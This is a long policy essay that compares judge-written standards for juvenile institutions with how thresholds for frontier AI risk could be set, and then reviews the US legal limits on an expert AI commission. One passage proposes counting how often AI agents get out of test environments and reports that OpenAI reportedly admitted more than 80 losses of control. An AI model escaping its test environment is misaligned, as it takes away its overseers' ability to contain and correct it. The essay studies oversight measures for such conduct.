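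The children in Puerto Rico won in part. The court required officials to better justify isolating some of them for long periods. Conditions still had to be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose. To decide whether they were, the court drew on a test that the Supreme Court had adopted the year before.

### *Youngberg v. Romeo*

Nicholas Romeo was 33 and had the mental capacity of an 18-month-old child. His mother could no longer manage him after his father died, and in 1974 a court committed him to Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities. He suffered at least 63 injuries there in a little over two years, some self-inflicted and some caused by other residents. Staff later tied him down for part of each day, and his mother sued.

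In 1982 the Supreme Court held that Romeo had a right to reasonable safety, to freedom from unreasonable restraint, and to whatever training was reasonable in view of those two interests. It didn't decide whether he had any broader right to treatment.

The Court then said that judges deciding whether an institution had done enough must presume that a qualified professional's decision is valid. They may find a violation only if the decision departs so far from accepted professional judgment, practice or standards that the person evidently wasn't exercising professional judgment. Judges should not choose between professionally acceptable options. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that there was "no reason to think judges or juries are better qualified" to make such decisions.

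Since *Youngberg*, a judge has had to decide only whether a competent professional could have made the institution's choice, not which expert is right. In the earlier Texas case, some witnesses wanted one houseparent for every 6 children and others would accept one for every 12, so Judge Justice had to find the minimum himself or make the parties agree on one. Under *Youngberg*, a qualified administrator who chose 12 would normally win, because respectable professionals supported that number. So would one who chose a caseload of 30, which one of the Texas witnesses thought acceptable.

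Much of what happened in Texas would still fail the *Youngberg* test. The guards who sent boys to the security wing weren't qualified to make treatment decisions, and punishing a boy for 15 days for gambling for candy was not a professional judgment. Gatesville's caseloads of 40 to 55 were well above what any witness recommended, but they are harder to classify because they may have resulted from a shortage of money rather than anyone's judgment. *Youngberg* protects individual professionals from paying damages when they fall short because of their budget, but it leaves unclear what a court should do about the institution.

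The test also makes current practice the standard, which Learned Hand refused to do in the tugboat case. If most institutions isolate children for a week, an administrator who does the same can defend it as accepted practice. And the professionals whose decisions the court presumes valid usually work for the institution the children are suing.

Romeo was a disabled adult who had committed no crime, but courts soon applied the ruling to delinquent children. A trial judge ordered an Oregon training school to meet standards published by several professional associations. In *Gary H. v. Hegstrom* (1987), a federal appeals court struck out that part of the order because the associations had described a model institution and the Constitution requires less.

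## Who should have written the juvenile standards, and what that says about AI

The general counsel of the Texas Youth Council, which had lost in court, didn't think courts should write policy, but still told Finley, "thank God Judge Justice was there". Some scholars also thought judges were the wrong people to write standards for treating children, while others doubted that anyone else would have done it.

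### Why a judge might be the wrong author

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), a paper he had circulated since 1957, the Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller argues that courts, unlike elections or markets, guarantee people a chance to present evidence and reasoned arguments to someone who must decide rationally. A task suits courts only if that chance remains meaningful.

Fuller's first example is a collection of paintings that a Mrs Timken left to two museums "in equal shares". Whether a museum should get the Renoir depends on whether it is also getting the Cézanne, which depends on who gets the Bellows, so there is no single issue for the lawyers to argue about. Fuller called such problems polycentric, or many-centred, and compared them to a spider web. A pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others, and a pull twice as hard may produce a completely different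 pattern.

A hospital can meet a staffing ratio by hiring staff or by discharging patients. To meet Judge Johnson's ratio for registered nurses, Bryce Hospital in Alabama could have hired 219 more nurses or, without hiring any, discharged all but 437 of its roughly 5,000 patients. Those discharges would have affected the patients' families, their home towns and the state's other services, none of which were parties to the case.

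Another of Fuller's examples is close to a safety threshold. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a crossing where someone was hurt. If that crossing is much like all the others, the railway now has a reason to build underpasses along the whole line, and blasting accidents during construction might kill more people than the underpasses would save. A court hearing one victim's case against one railway is poorly placed to find that out.

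Fuller admitted that nearly every lawsuit is polycentric to some degree, so the question is how much. He thought judges could handle more polycentricity if they revised their precedents as unforeseen problems came up. For strongly polycentric problems, he saw only two suitable methods: direction by a manager and agreement between the parties. Judge Justice in effect tried the second when he told the two sides in Texas to draft a plan together.

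In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), Donald Horowitz made a similar argument from four case studies, concluding that courts lacked the resources for the social problems then reaching them. A judge sees one dispute at a time and can't choose which. The parties describe it in terms of rights, which may leave out costs and alternatives. Courts are good at establishing what two people did but much worse at working out how people generally behave, and they have no routine for checking whether a ruling worked.

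One of the four cases was Gerald Gault's. The Supreme Court had suggested that fair procedure might help to reform a child, because children who feel cheated by a court will resist its help. Horowitz examined that belief and what happened after the ruling. Later research supports his doubts about the ruling's effects. *Procedural Reform and the Reduction of Discretion* found that the new legal protections had little effect on what lawyers and judges did in juvenile courts or on how cases ended.

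The pattern was the same in Texas, where half of the children who answered the questionnaire had never had a lawyer. But a federal court had sent out the questionnaire. Judge Justice was doing the kind of checking that Horowitz thought courts were bad at, although only because two lawyers had happened to visit one school.

The political scientist Stephen Wasby (1978), reviewing the book in *Book Reviews*, thought it came close to being a polemic. He complained that Horowitz had set aside earlier research, picked cases that would confirm what people already believed about courts, and seldom compared courts with other institutions. He wrote that courts look much better beside other branches of government than in isolation. This objection is strong in the case of Texas, where the alternative to Judge Justice in 1973 was an agency whose guards were punching boys in the stomach.

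### Why he might be the only one available

Abram Chayes, also at Harvard, had defended these cases in 1976. He thought a new kind of lawsuit had appeared, in which the judge supervises continuing reform instead of awarding damages for past harm. He also thought courts had some unexpected advantages in running such reform. Each side has a strong incentive to find information the other would rather hide. The judge can appoint experts, fit the order to one institution and change it later. A court also has to respond to people with a grievance, whom a legislature or government department can ignore.

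Chayes expected some of the best-known attempts by courts to manage state institutions to fail, and he conceded that a judge has little basis for deciding what the state should give up to pay for the changes a court orders. Horowitz (1983) made the same point in *Decreeing Organizational Change*, warning of "capricious budgetary ramifications". A state that hires psychologists for one institution under a court order may take the money from another institution where nobody has sued.

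Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin published the fullest defence in 1998. They studied court-ordered reform in adult prisons, including those of Texas, where Judge Justice presided again. They accepted that the judges were making policy and thought it normal and legitimate for judges to do so. They also found that the judges had invented less than critics supposed. The judges took much of the detail from existing standards, such as those of the American Correctional Association, a professional body, and the rules of the federal prison service.

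A judge who borrows existing standards no longer has to work out from scratch how many toilets a prison needs, which answers part of Horowitz's objection. In *Beyond the Hero Judge*, a review of the book, Schlanger (1999) puts more weight on the parties. Prisoners' lawyers choose the targets and propose the remedies, and officials who want a bigger budget may not resist much. The Texas Youth Council's director, who used the ruling as a "hammer" on the legislature, fits her account.

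A borrowed standard is still only as good as the profession it comes from. National Affairs' *The “right to treatment”*, an essay hostile to the movement, describes reformers and mental health professionals caught up in a "romance with the community", whose promises mostly failed. In the spring of 1974, a few months before Judge Justice issued his opinion, the sociologist Robert Martinson published a review of 231 studies of rehabilitation, which found that, with few exceptions, the programmes hadn't reduced reoffending. He withdrew part of that conclusion in 1979, and later research found that some programmes do help. But when the judge was writing minimum standards for treatment, many experts were losing confidence that treatment worked.

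### Twenty-three volumes

During the Texas case, a much larger group was writing standards for the whole of juvenile justice. The Institute of Judicial Administration, a research body at New York University, began planning the project in 1971, and the American Bar Association (ABA) joined in 1973. According to IJA-ABA's *Standards Relating to Corrections Administration* (1980), a commission of 29 people, about half of them lawyers and judges, supervised four drafting committees with more than 100 members, including psychiatrists, social workers, educators and police specialists. More than 30 scholars wrote the drafts. The commission published the drafts in 1975 and 1976, invited comments, and revised them.

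The committee on treatment and corrections included Judge Justice and Jerome Miller, the witness who had told him that staffing ratios meant little at Mountain View. So the court and the commission drew on some of the same people. The commission gave them more time and colleagues from other fields, and had them consider the whole country. It also let outsiders object before anything became final. After two commissioners pressed the point, for example, the standards came to allow tranquillisers only where a doctor independent of the department monitored the effects.

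IJA-ABA's *Standards Relating to Dispositions*, the volume on sentencing, says research had revealed little about the causes of juvenile crime and "even less about its possible cures". The commission therefore didn't base its rules on any theory of rehabilitation. It said courts should respond to what a child had done, rather than to predictions of what the child might do next. Under its standards, if the state couldn't provide the services a sentence required, the judge had to choose a different sentence that was no more severe, or let the child go.

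The commission was less decisive about numbers. Before the final vote, it agreed to put square brackets around every time limit and institutional size limit, to mark them as recommendations that states could vary. A maximum of 20 children in a residential institution became "[twelve to twenty]". Like the Texas judge, who had ordered "adequate" numbers of caseworkers, the commission could not find a figure that all the experts would support.

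The ABA approved 17 of the 23 volumes in February 1979 and three more later. Juvenile court judges strongly opposed a volume that would have ended their courts' power over truants and runaways, and the ABA never approved it. By then the text was already becoming dated. According to the preface, the volumes could not take account of changes in law and society since they were drafted.

The Pennsylvania Child Advocate hoped the standards would replace right-to-treatment lawsuits as the main tool of reform. But the ABA is a private association, so its approval bound nobody. Some states and courts used parts of the standards, while many legislatures moved towards harsher punishment. Kaufman, the federal judge who had chaired the commission, still called juvenile justice a "crazy-quilt" system in his 1982 lecture *The Child in Trouble*.

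### What Congress was willing to write

Congress passed the Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention Act within weeks of the Texas opinion in 1974. The Act offered states money on conditions, rather than setting staffing ratios. The two most important conditions were that states stop locking up children for offences such as truancy and that they keep children in custody away from adult prisoners. Most states accepted. In 1991 Congress's auditors reported that states were detaining far fewer children for such offences, but thought the monitoring needed work.

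Congress had already weakened the first rule in 1980 by letting judges lock up a truant or runaway who had disobeyed a court order. In practice, disobeying the order could mean running away again. Even so, legislatures are good at writing this sort of standard. Deciding whether a state should jail a child who has committed no crime doesn't require expertise in psychology, and an inspector can see whether the state has done it.

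The Act called for national standards to supply the technical detail and set up an advisory committee to recommend them. The committee published a full set in 1980. This committee was the closest the United States came to a national commission for juvenile treatment standards, but it lacked quasi-legislative power because states were free to ignore its standards. Pennsylvania's legislature had considered its own statute earlier. Furman and Conners describe a bill, first introduced in 1967–68 mainly as a basis for public hearings, that would have guaranteed every patient in a public mental hospital a minimum standard of treatment.

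By the 1980s, judges, professional associations and a federal committee had all produced standards, but nobody had checked on a large scale whether institutions that met them were any better.

### Whether the standards made anyone safer

In 1988 Congress ordered a national study of juvenile institutions and how closely they followed professional standards. The resulting report, *Conditions of Confinement* (Parent, Leiter and colleagues, 1994), covered all 984 public and private detention centres, reception centres, training schools and ranches in the country, which held about 65,000 children. The study used a 1991 census and a postal survey of every institution, and experienced administrators visited 95 of them for two days each. The researchers turned the professional standards into 46 criteria in 12 areas, from living space to education.

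*Conditions of Confinement*, the 1993 summary by Parent, Leiter and colleagues, reports that conformity was patchy. Only 20% of the children were in institutions that met all three criteria for security, and 26% were in institutions that met all six for health care. The highest figure was 85%, for recreation. Most institutions had several failings, and few had none or very many, so closing the worst would have helped only a small share of the children.

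The researchers then compared each institution's conformity to the standards with the number of injuries, escapes and suicidal acts it reported for the previous 30 days.

| What the standard required | Share of children in institutions that met it | Link with results |
|---|---|---|
| Enough supervising staff, about 1 for every 11 children | 36% | None with injuries; fewer suicidal acts in detention centres |
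| Assigning rooms according to each child's risk | 62% | None with injuries or escapes |
| A written plan for preventing suicide | Almost 90% | None with suicidal acts |
| Checking suicidal children at least every four minutes | About 50% | None with suicidal acts |
| Screening for suicide risk on arrival | About 75% | Fewer suicidal acts |

Staff often told the researchers that having more colleagues would reduce injuries, but the figures didn't support this. Injuries were more common where institutions were crowded, where children slept in large dormitories, and where staff kept the living units locked all day. Institutions with high staff turnover also had more injuries to staff and more suicidal behaviour. Surprisingly, an institution's share of violent offenders made no difference to injuries.

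Institutions sometimes met a standard while an obvious danger remained. Most children were in places that had passed recent fire inspections, yet the visitors found many buildings with unmarked exits and a few where furniture blocked the way out. Conformity with the education and treatment standards was fairly high, but nobody had data on what the children needed or whether they were learning, so the researchers couldn't say whether the programmes were any good, even where they met the standards.

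They concluded that high conformity didn't generally bring better conditions, and that the standards paid too much attention to "procedural regularity" and too little to results. The finding is striking but has limits. The institutions reported their own incidents, and injuries included sports accidents as well as assaults. Nearly 2,000 children were hurt in the 30 days, only about two per institution, so much of the variation between institutions must have been luck. Institutions that expect trouble may also hire more staff, which could hide a real benefit.

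The evidence on staff training is also uncertain. The 1993 summary links training with less suicidal behaviour, but the study's director wrote that year that there was no link, in *Juvenile Justice*, a journal of OJJDP, the federal office that the 1974 Act created. Some standards, such as the limits on crowding, plainly did matter. The four-minute rule may also save lives without reducing the number of attempts, since a child who tries to hang himself can suffer brain damage within about four minutes.

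Five expert bodies, including the IJA-ABA commission and the American Correctional Association, wrote the standards the study tested. Judges did not write them, although the study is sometimes read as a verdict on courts. If written standards often fail to improve conditions, giving the job to a commission instead of a judge won't help much unless the commission writes a different kind of standard.

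### Counting injuries

The researchers wanted standards that named a result, such as a low rate of injury, and let institutions decide how to achieve it. In 1995 OJJDP paid an association of juvenile corrections administrators to develop such standards. According to OJJDP's *Performance-Based Measures* (1999), the association chose six areas, defined good performance in each, and then worked out how to measure it. It tried the measures at 18 institutions and extended the programme to 12 more in 1998. The Performance-based Standards project's *Performance-Based Standards for Youth Correction and Detention Facilities* (2000) lists 22 standards. An institution might track injuries per 100 days of confinement and compare its rate with those of other institutions.

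This took more than 20 years from the Texas opinion. Injuries are easy to count, but it was hard to agree on what to count. MacKenzie, Styve and Gover say in *Performance-Based Standards for Juvenile Corrections* that everyone can see why information matters, but deciding which information to collect and how to use it is much harder. A commission has to decide what an institution is for before it can judge whether it is succeeding.

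The PbS Learning Institute (2011), which now runs the programme, says the federal study showed that accreditation standards "did not make a difference". That claim is stronger than the evidence, for the reasons above. It is also hard to know how much difference the new measures make, because institutions volunteer for the programme and supply their own figures. An institution that records every bruise will look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

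### Frameworks and suicide plans

None of these writers had AI in mind, so any lesson for AI is an inference from their evidence.

Counting nurses is less like counting floating-point operations than it first appears. Judge Johnson's ratio was supposed to ensure that patients got care, whereas the 10^26 threshold only picks out models that deserve attention, and a crude measure may be good enough for that.

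The safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require are much more like the suicide-prevention plans. Both are documents that someone must write, and an inspector can confirm that they exist. The suicide-prevention plans often failed to say where a suicidal child should sleep, although children in single rooms were at higher risk. Similarly, even in Illinois, which requires a yearly audit, an auditor could find a company fully compliant when its framework does nothing to prevent a disaster.

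A legislature that wanted to avoid this mistake would require someone to test whether compliance goes with fewer incidents. That is harder for frontier AI than it was for juvenile institutions, because Parent and colleagues had 984 institutions to compare, while the drafters of the European code expected it to cover perhaps 5 to 15 companies. That is too few for any statistical method to show much, so researchers would have to compare individual models, tests and incidents instead.

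Outcomes are also much rarer. Children in custody committed 2.4 suicidal acts per 100 children in a month, so a large institution could see within a year whether things were improving. The limit on AI deaths modelled on the nuclear regulators' ratio came to a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 10 million people. If the true chance were exactly that high, the chance of seeing no disaster in n years would be:

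(1 − 1/50,000)^n

This doesn't fall below 5% until n reaches about 150,000. A safe record of a few years is therefore almost no evidence that a developer is within the limit.

A commission could still set standards for results that happen often enough to count. It could hide dangerous abilities in models and measure how many a developer's testers find, or count how often agents get out of a test environment and how long it takes someone to notice. These measures are closer to what matters than the list of topics a framework covers. But they would have the same problem as the record of bruises. OpenAI has reportedly admitted more than 80 losses of control, and a company with no monitoring would report none. The commission would need its own people to check the figures, or companies would benefit from not monitoring.

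The IJA-ABA commission's default rule may be its most useful idea for AI law, because it works when the science is weak. The commission couldn't say which treatments worked, so it decided who should bear the consequences when the state failed to provide any. An AI statute could require developers to take the precautions that a dangerous ability would require unless they can show that their tests would detect it. Choosing that default is a value judgment, which a legislature could make without understanding the tests. The commission's other principle, responding to past conduct rather than predictions, would be a bad guide to catastrophic risk, since the first incident might kill millions.

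### Where AI is a different case

The best argument for judges in the juvenile cases was that nobody else would listen to the children. They couldn't vote, many of their parents were poor, and the state had locked them up out of sight. A legislature could neglect them for decades without political consequences. The people a dangerous AI model might harm include nearly every voter, and voters have begun to tell pollsters that they care. Congress may still be slow, but not because the people at risk lack political power. Courts have a stronger claim to set standards in the suits over chatbots and children, where those who were hurt are again young and often isolated.

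The children also had constitutional rights, at least to be free of beatings and long spells of pointless isolation, but the Constitution gives nobody a right to safe AI models from a private company. A judge in an AI case has to work with negligence, nuisance and consumer law, all of which a legislature can change by statute.

The Texas schools were also easier to inspect, because Judge Justice's observers could see the conditions for themselves. An observer could spend months at an AI company without learning whether a model had an ability that nobody had thought to test for. But some of OpenAI's alleged failures, such as poor oversight during testing, resemble a school leaving boys in the dark, and a judge can deal with them in much the same way.

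In the juvenile cases, the judge only had to stop harm that had already happened many times, whereas a threshold for catastrophic risk concerns something that has never happened. The Texas and Alabama rulings that are easiest to defend, such as those on tear gas and toilets, dealt with conditions that a witness could describe. Most of the trouble came from rulings that required a prediction, such as how much a psychologist would help.

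Each order also bound only one state or institution, so if Judge Justice was wrong about coeducation, children in Ohio weren't harmed. An order against one AI developer has wider effects, which could make the public safer or less safe. If a court made OpenAI delay its next model by six months for extra tests, customers might move to a company that tests less, and the public could end up in more danger than before. This is the same problem as in Fuller's underpass example. A rule that binds every developer avoids it, but a court deciding a case against one company can't write one.

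Horowitz's old objection to judges, that their orders have capricious effects on public budgets, hardly applies to AI companies. When a court orders more psychologists for a state hospital, taxpayers pay and some other public service may suffer, but if it orders better containment at an AI company, the shareholders pay.

Borrowing standards is harder to defend. The judges Feeley and Rubin studied could take theirs from a profession with a long history and thousands of members. A judge who looks for accepted practice in frontier AI will find the published frameworks of a few companies, probably including the defendant. Deferring to professional judgment, as the Supreme Court told judges to do in *Youngberg*, could then mean letting the company decide whether it had been careful.

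### What Bazelon asked for

Judge Bazelon seems at first to have held opposite views. He let courts examine whether Charles Rouse's psychiatric treatment was adequate, but in the leaded petrol case he wanted judges to stay out of the science.

The two positions are closer than they look. In *Tribby v. Cameron* (1967), a follow-up to Rouse's case, Bazelon wrote that a court should review a hospital's choice of treatment much as it would review an agency's, by making sure that the hospital had considered the relevant information and reached a reasonable decision. The court shouldn't decide for itself what treatment the patient needed. He demanded that the experts do their job and explain themselves, as he did with the Environmental Protection Agency, and he never wrote a list of ratios like Judge Johnson's.

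The one real difference was what the court could do when the science was too hard. Rouse was locked up, and if the hospital couldn't justify itself, the court could eventually release him without needing to understand psychiatry. In the petrol case, striking down the rule would have left more lead in the air, so the court had no safe choice to fall back on.

If California won its suit against OpenAI, the judge could take Bazelon's approach and order the company to write a plan for secure testing, have outside specialists try to defeat it, and report every failure. The judge would then only have to decide whether OpenAI had done these things and responded sensibly to what the specialists found. Judge Johnson tried something similar in Alabama before he issued his own ratios.

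## Whether US law still lets an expert body set binding thresholds

The federal committee that published juvenile standards in 1980 could only recommend them to states. Congress can still give an AI commission more power by letting its experts set thresholds that companies must obey, but the Supreme Court increasingly expects Congress to grant such power explicitly. Since June 2026, Congress also generally can't stop the president from firing the experts.

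### Who decides what a statute means

From 1984 to 2024, the *Chevron* rule required federal judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's view may persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it early and has stuck to it, but it doesn't bind them.

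Justice Elena Kagan dissented. She expected courts to play a commanding role in questions including "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?", The New Republic reported. She also gave the example of whether a certain chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the drug laws. The Food and Drug Administration has scientists who can work that out, and she didn't know many judges who would feel confident trying.

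*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that Kagan probably overstated the effect of *Loper Bright* on AI, because Congress can still tell an agency to define a term. The majority acknowledged this and gave examples, including a law on reporting defects at nuclear facilities. That law covers any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides what counts as such a hazard, and a court checks only that it stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. An AI statute could use nearly the same wording.

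### How much Congress may hand over

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give it away. But Congress can let an agency write binding rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test is easy to pass. The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on nondelegation grounds only twice, both times in 1935.

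The most useful precedent for safety thresholds is *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001). The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit air pollutants to the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. A lower court thought Congress should have given the agency some way to decide how much pollution was too much, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Under that ruling, Congress could leave even an acceptability threshold for AI to an agency, though the earlier arguments about who should make value judgments would still apply.

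The Court declined to tighten the doctrine in 2025. American telecoms companies pay part of their revenue into a fund that subsidises service for rural and poor customers, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate or cap for these payments. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter, and by 2025 it was more than a third of the revenue it applied to. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the justices ruled 6–3 that Congress had sufficiently guided and constrained the FCC.

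The case also involved a private company, which estimates the fund's costs and the contributors' revenue so that the FCC can calculate the rate. Private bodies get less leeway than agencies. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The FCC's arrangement survived because the commission kept all decision-making power and used the company only for "non-binding advice".

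Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can fail an assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) without breaking the law. This makes the policy weaker but probably gives the bill a better chance in court. If Congress wanted failure to have legal consequences, having the Under Secretary review the IVO's findings and issue the order would be safer in court.

Three justices dissented in the FCC case, including Neil Gorsuch, who has wanted a stricter test for years. *Legal Considerations* describes his view that Congress must make the relevant policy decisions itself and leave agencies only to "fill up the details". If the Court adopted this test, an agency could probably still adjust a compute threshold, since that looks like a detail once Congress has decided which models it is worried about. But Congress would probably have to decide how much catastrophic risk the public should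 accept, because that looks like a policy decision.

States have their own versions of these limits. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down a New York City Board of Health rule against selling sugary drinks in cups larger than 16 ounces. The court said the board, made up largely of health specialists, had made a policy choice that belonged to the elected City Council. Companies will probably cite that case if the New York office that implements the RAISE Act ever tries to set a level of acceptable risk.

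### Old statutes and new problems

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over something of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised that power. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The EPA had relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act for a plan to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Court held that the section was too vague to support such a large change.

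In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court applied similar scepticism to the president. A 1977 law lets him "regulate" imports during an emergency, and Trump had used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Court ruled 6–3 that the law doesn't authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only two other justices joined him on that point. The three liberal justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

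The tariff case shows the legal risk of trying to limit AI without a new law. No federal statute was written to govern training runs. President Biden's order based its reporting duty for large models on the Defense Production Act of 1950, but no court ruled on whether the act allowed this. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that the act's power to allocate resources exists to make factories produce more. Using it to restrict data centres would be the sort of novel reading that the Court rejected in the tariff case. The reporting duty might have survived a challenge, because requiring a company to report on a model is a much smaller step than stopping it from training one.

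### Collecting the fine

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, of misleading investors. One of its own administrative judges heard the case, and the commission fined Jarkesy and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had a right to a jury trial, because the SEC was seeking a fine for conduct very similar to fraud, and juries have traditionally decided fraud cases.

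*Jarkesy* may affect who applies a threshold, but it doesn't affect an agency's power to write one. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let a federal agency impose workplace safety fines without a jury because Congress had created duties that didn't exist at common law. That precedent still stands. A fine for training an unregistered model above a compute threshold looks like the fines in *Atlas Roofing*. A fine for deceiving the agency about test results looks more like the one in *Jarkesy*, and a fine for careless testing could fall under either precedent.

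Congress can avoid the problem by making the agency sue in federal court. A jury would then decide whether the developer had broken the rule, and the judge would set the fine. This would work well enough for a compute threshold. With a capability threshold, jurors would have to decide whether a model could really help someone make a weapon, and in the experiments described earlier, jurors did poorly at spotting flawed studies. If the agency wanted only an order to fix a safeguard, and no fine, a judge would generally decide the case without a jury.

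### Firing the experts

Most American expert commissions have relied on a case about William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman who sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and opposed President Franklin Roosevelt's policies. Roosevelt fired him in 1933, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

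In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the estate. It accepted that the president could fire purely executive officials. But it described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative", because the commission filled in the details of a general law and reported to Congress, and "quasi-judicial", because it heard cases and assisted courts. Congress could therefore limit the president's power to fire the commissioners, and it went on to create many more agencies on that basis.

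In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners from the Federal Trade Commission, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone using it on his behalf. An agency that carries out a law against private parties is using executive power, he wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". Writing binding rules is part of that power.

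An AI commission could therefore still have the power to set binding rules, once called quasi-legislative power, but that no longer protects its members from being fired by the president. The ruling makes little difference to the FRONTIER Act, whose Under Secretary is an ordinary Commerce Department official. It matters much more to proposals for a commission modelled on the NRC. Trump had already fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

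The Federal Reserve is the one exception so far. On the day of the *Slaughter* ruling, the Court held 5–4 that the president still needs cause to remove the Fed's governors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the Fed's resemblance to the first national banks, which Congress had kept independent of the president. The report suggests that courts may look for similar early examples in future cases. A frontier AI commission would struggle to find one, because nobody regulated anything much like AI in 1791.

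Some protection remains. The Court did not decide the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or of lower-ranking officials appointed by agency heads. It also said that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work. A commission that only investigated models and recommended thresholds to Congress could probably keep its independence, but Congress would have to vote on each recommendation, which would cause delays.

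The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) also describes procedural options, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or a supermajority for any decision. Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to change a threshold. A president who fired the two opposition members could stop the commission from acting but couldn't get a change through with the remaining three. The effect on safety would depend on the threshold already in force. Deadlock would preserve a strict threshold set by Congress, but a compute threshold gets weaker every year if nobody can lower it.

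Firing commissioners doesn't repeal their rules. To change those rules, their replacements would need a new rulemaking, with reasons that would hold up in court. This is an obstacle for a president who wants to relax a threshold before a favoured company's next release. The protection is weaker if the commission can exempt individual models or decline to enforce its rules, since it can do both more quietly than it can change a rule.

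Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences, because Congress gave these agencies wide powers on the assumption that the president wouldn't control them, and now he does. Congress can delegate powers with a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to take them back, since a president would probably veto the bill. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, defended the older view that some decisions should depend on expertise as well as on who holds office, and listed nuclear energy first among them. Whichever justice is right, if Congress delegates AI thresholds now, it should assume it is delegating them to the president.

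### A commission that writes numbers for judges

The US Sentencing Commission is an expert body that Congress placed, unusually, in the judicial branch. Congress created it in 1984 because judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. The president appoints its seven voting members, some of them judges, with the Senate's consent and may remove them only for good cause.

The commission wrote a table with 43 levels of seriousness and six categories of criminal history. Each of its 258 boxes gives a range of months in prison. A first offender at level 20, for example, gets 33 to 41 months. Judges originally had to stay within the range except in unusual cases.

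In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the US Sentencing Commission 8–1, rejecting a defendant's argument that Congress had delegated too much power to it. Congress had given the commission goals, lists of factors to consider and a limit on the width of each sentencing range. Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, called the commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress" and predicted that legislators would find such bodies very convenient for avoiding hard choices.

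The US Sentencing Commission's amendments take effect after about six months unless Congress passes a law to stop them. In 1995 the commission tried to end a rule that treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder, because the rule mainly affected Black defendants and the commission thought the evidence didn't justify it. Congress and President Clinton blocked the change, regarding the ratio as theirs to set even though the commission had the better evidence. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010.

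The sentencing guidelines lost their binding force for a different reason. A jury convicted Freddie Booker of a crack offence for which the guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months. The judge then found that he had dealt much more of the drug and had obstructed justice, and gave him 30 years. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find the facts that raise a mandatory range. It therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and explain why they depart from it. They sentenced within it in about 70% of cases shortly before the ruling, and do so in fewer than half now.

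Congress couldn't use *Mistretta* to rebuild an independent AI regulator inside the judicial branch, because writing rules that bind companies is an executive power under *Slaughter*. But a commission there could write guidelines for judges who hear AI cases. It might say how often a developer's tests may miss a dangerous ability before relying on them becomes careless, since judges currently have no source for that number. Judges could depart from the guidelines if they gave reasons. Congress would have to create a federal claim for the guidelines to work in most cases, because negligence is a matter of state law.

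### A rule at 3 × 10^25

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring developers to test every "frontier model" and report to an agency before release, but doesn't define the term. The agency adopts a rule that a frontier model is one trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations challenges the rule in court.

The company's best argument is that the agency has misread the statute. In 2010 the Department of Energy faced a similar challenge after it defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers said that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. *Legal Considerations* recounts that the department won under *Chevron* because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today the judge would instead choose the better of the two readings.

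The company would point out that three state laws and a presidential order had all put the line at 10^26, and that Congress presumably knew this when it used the term. The agency would answer that training has become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, its threshold buys what 10^26 bought about 13 months earlier:

10^26 ÷ 3^1.1 ≈ 3 × 10^25

But this helps the company, which can reply that "frontier" means the most advanced models, not models as good as last year's. The agency might say that Congress cared about danger rather than rank, but the word alone gives a judge little reason to believe that. The agency could also argue that Congress implicitly left the definition to it by putting it in charge of testing, but courts accept that argument less readily than they did before *Loper Bright*.

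If the law required a licence for every frontier model, the company would also argue that the agency was claiming power over a major industry without clear authorisation. That argument would be weaker if the law required only testing and reporting. A nondelegation challenge would probably fail in either case.

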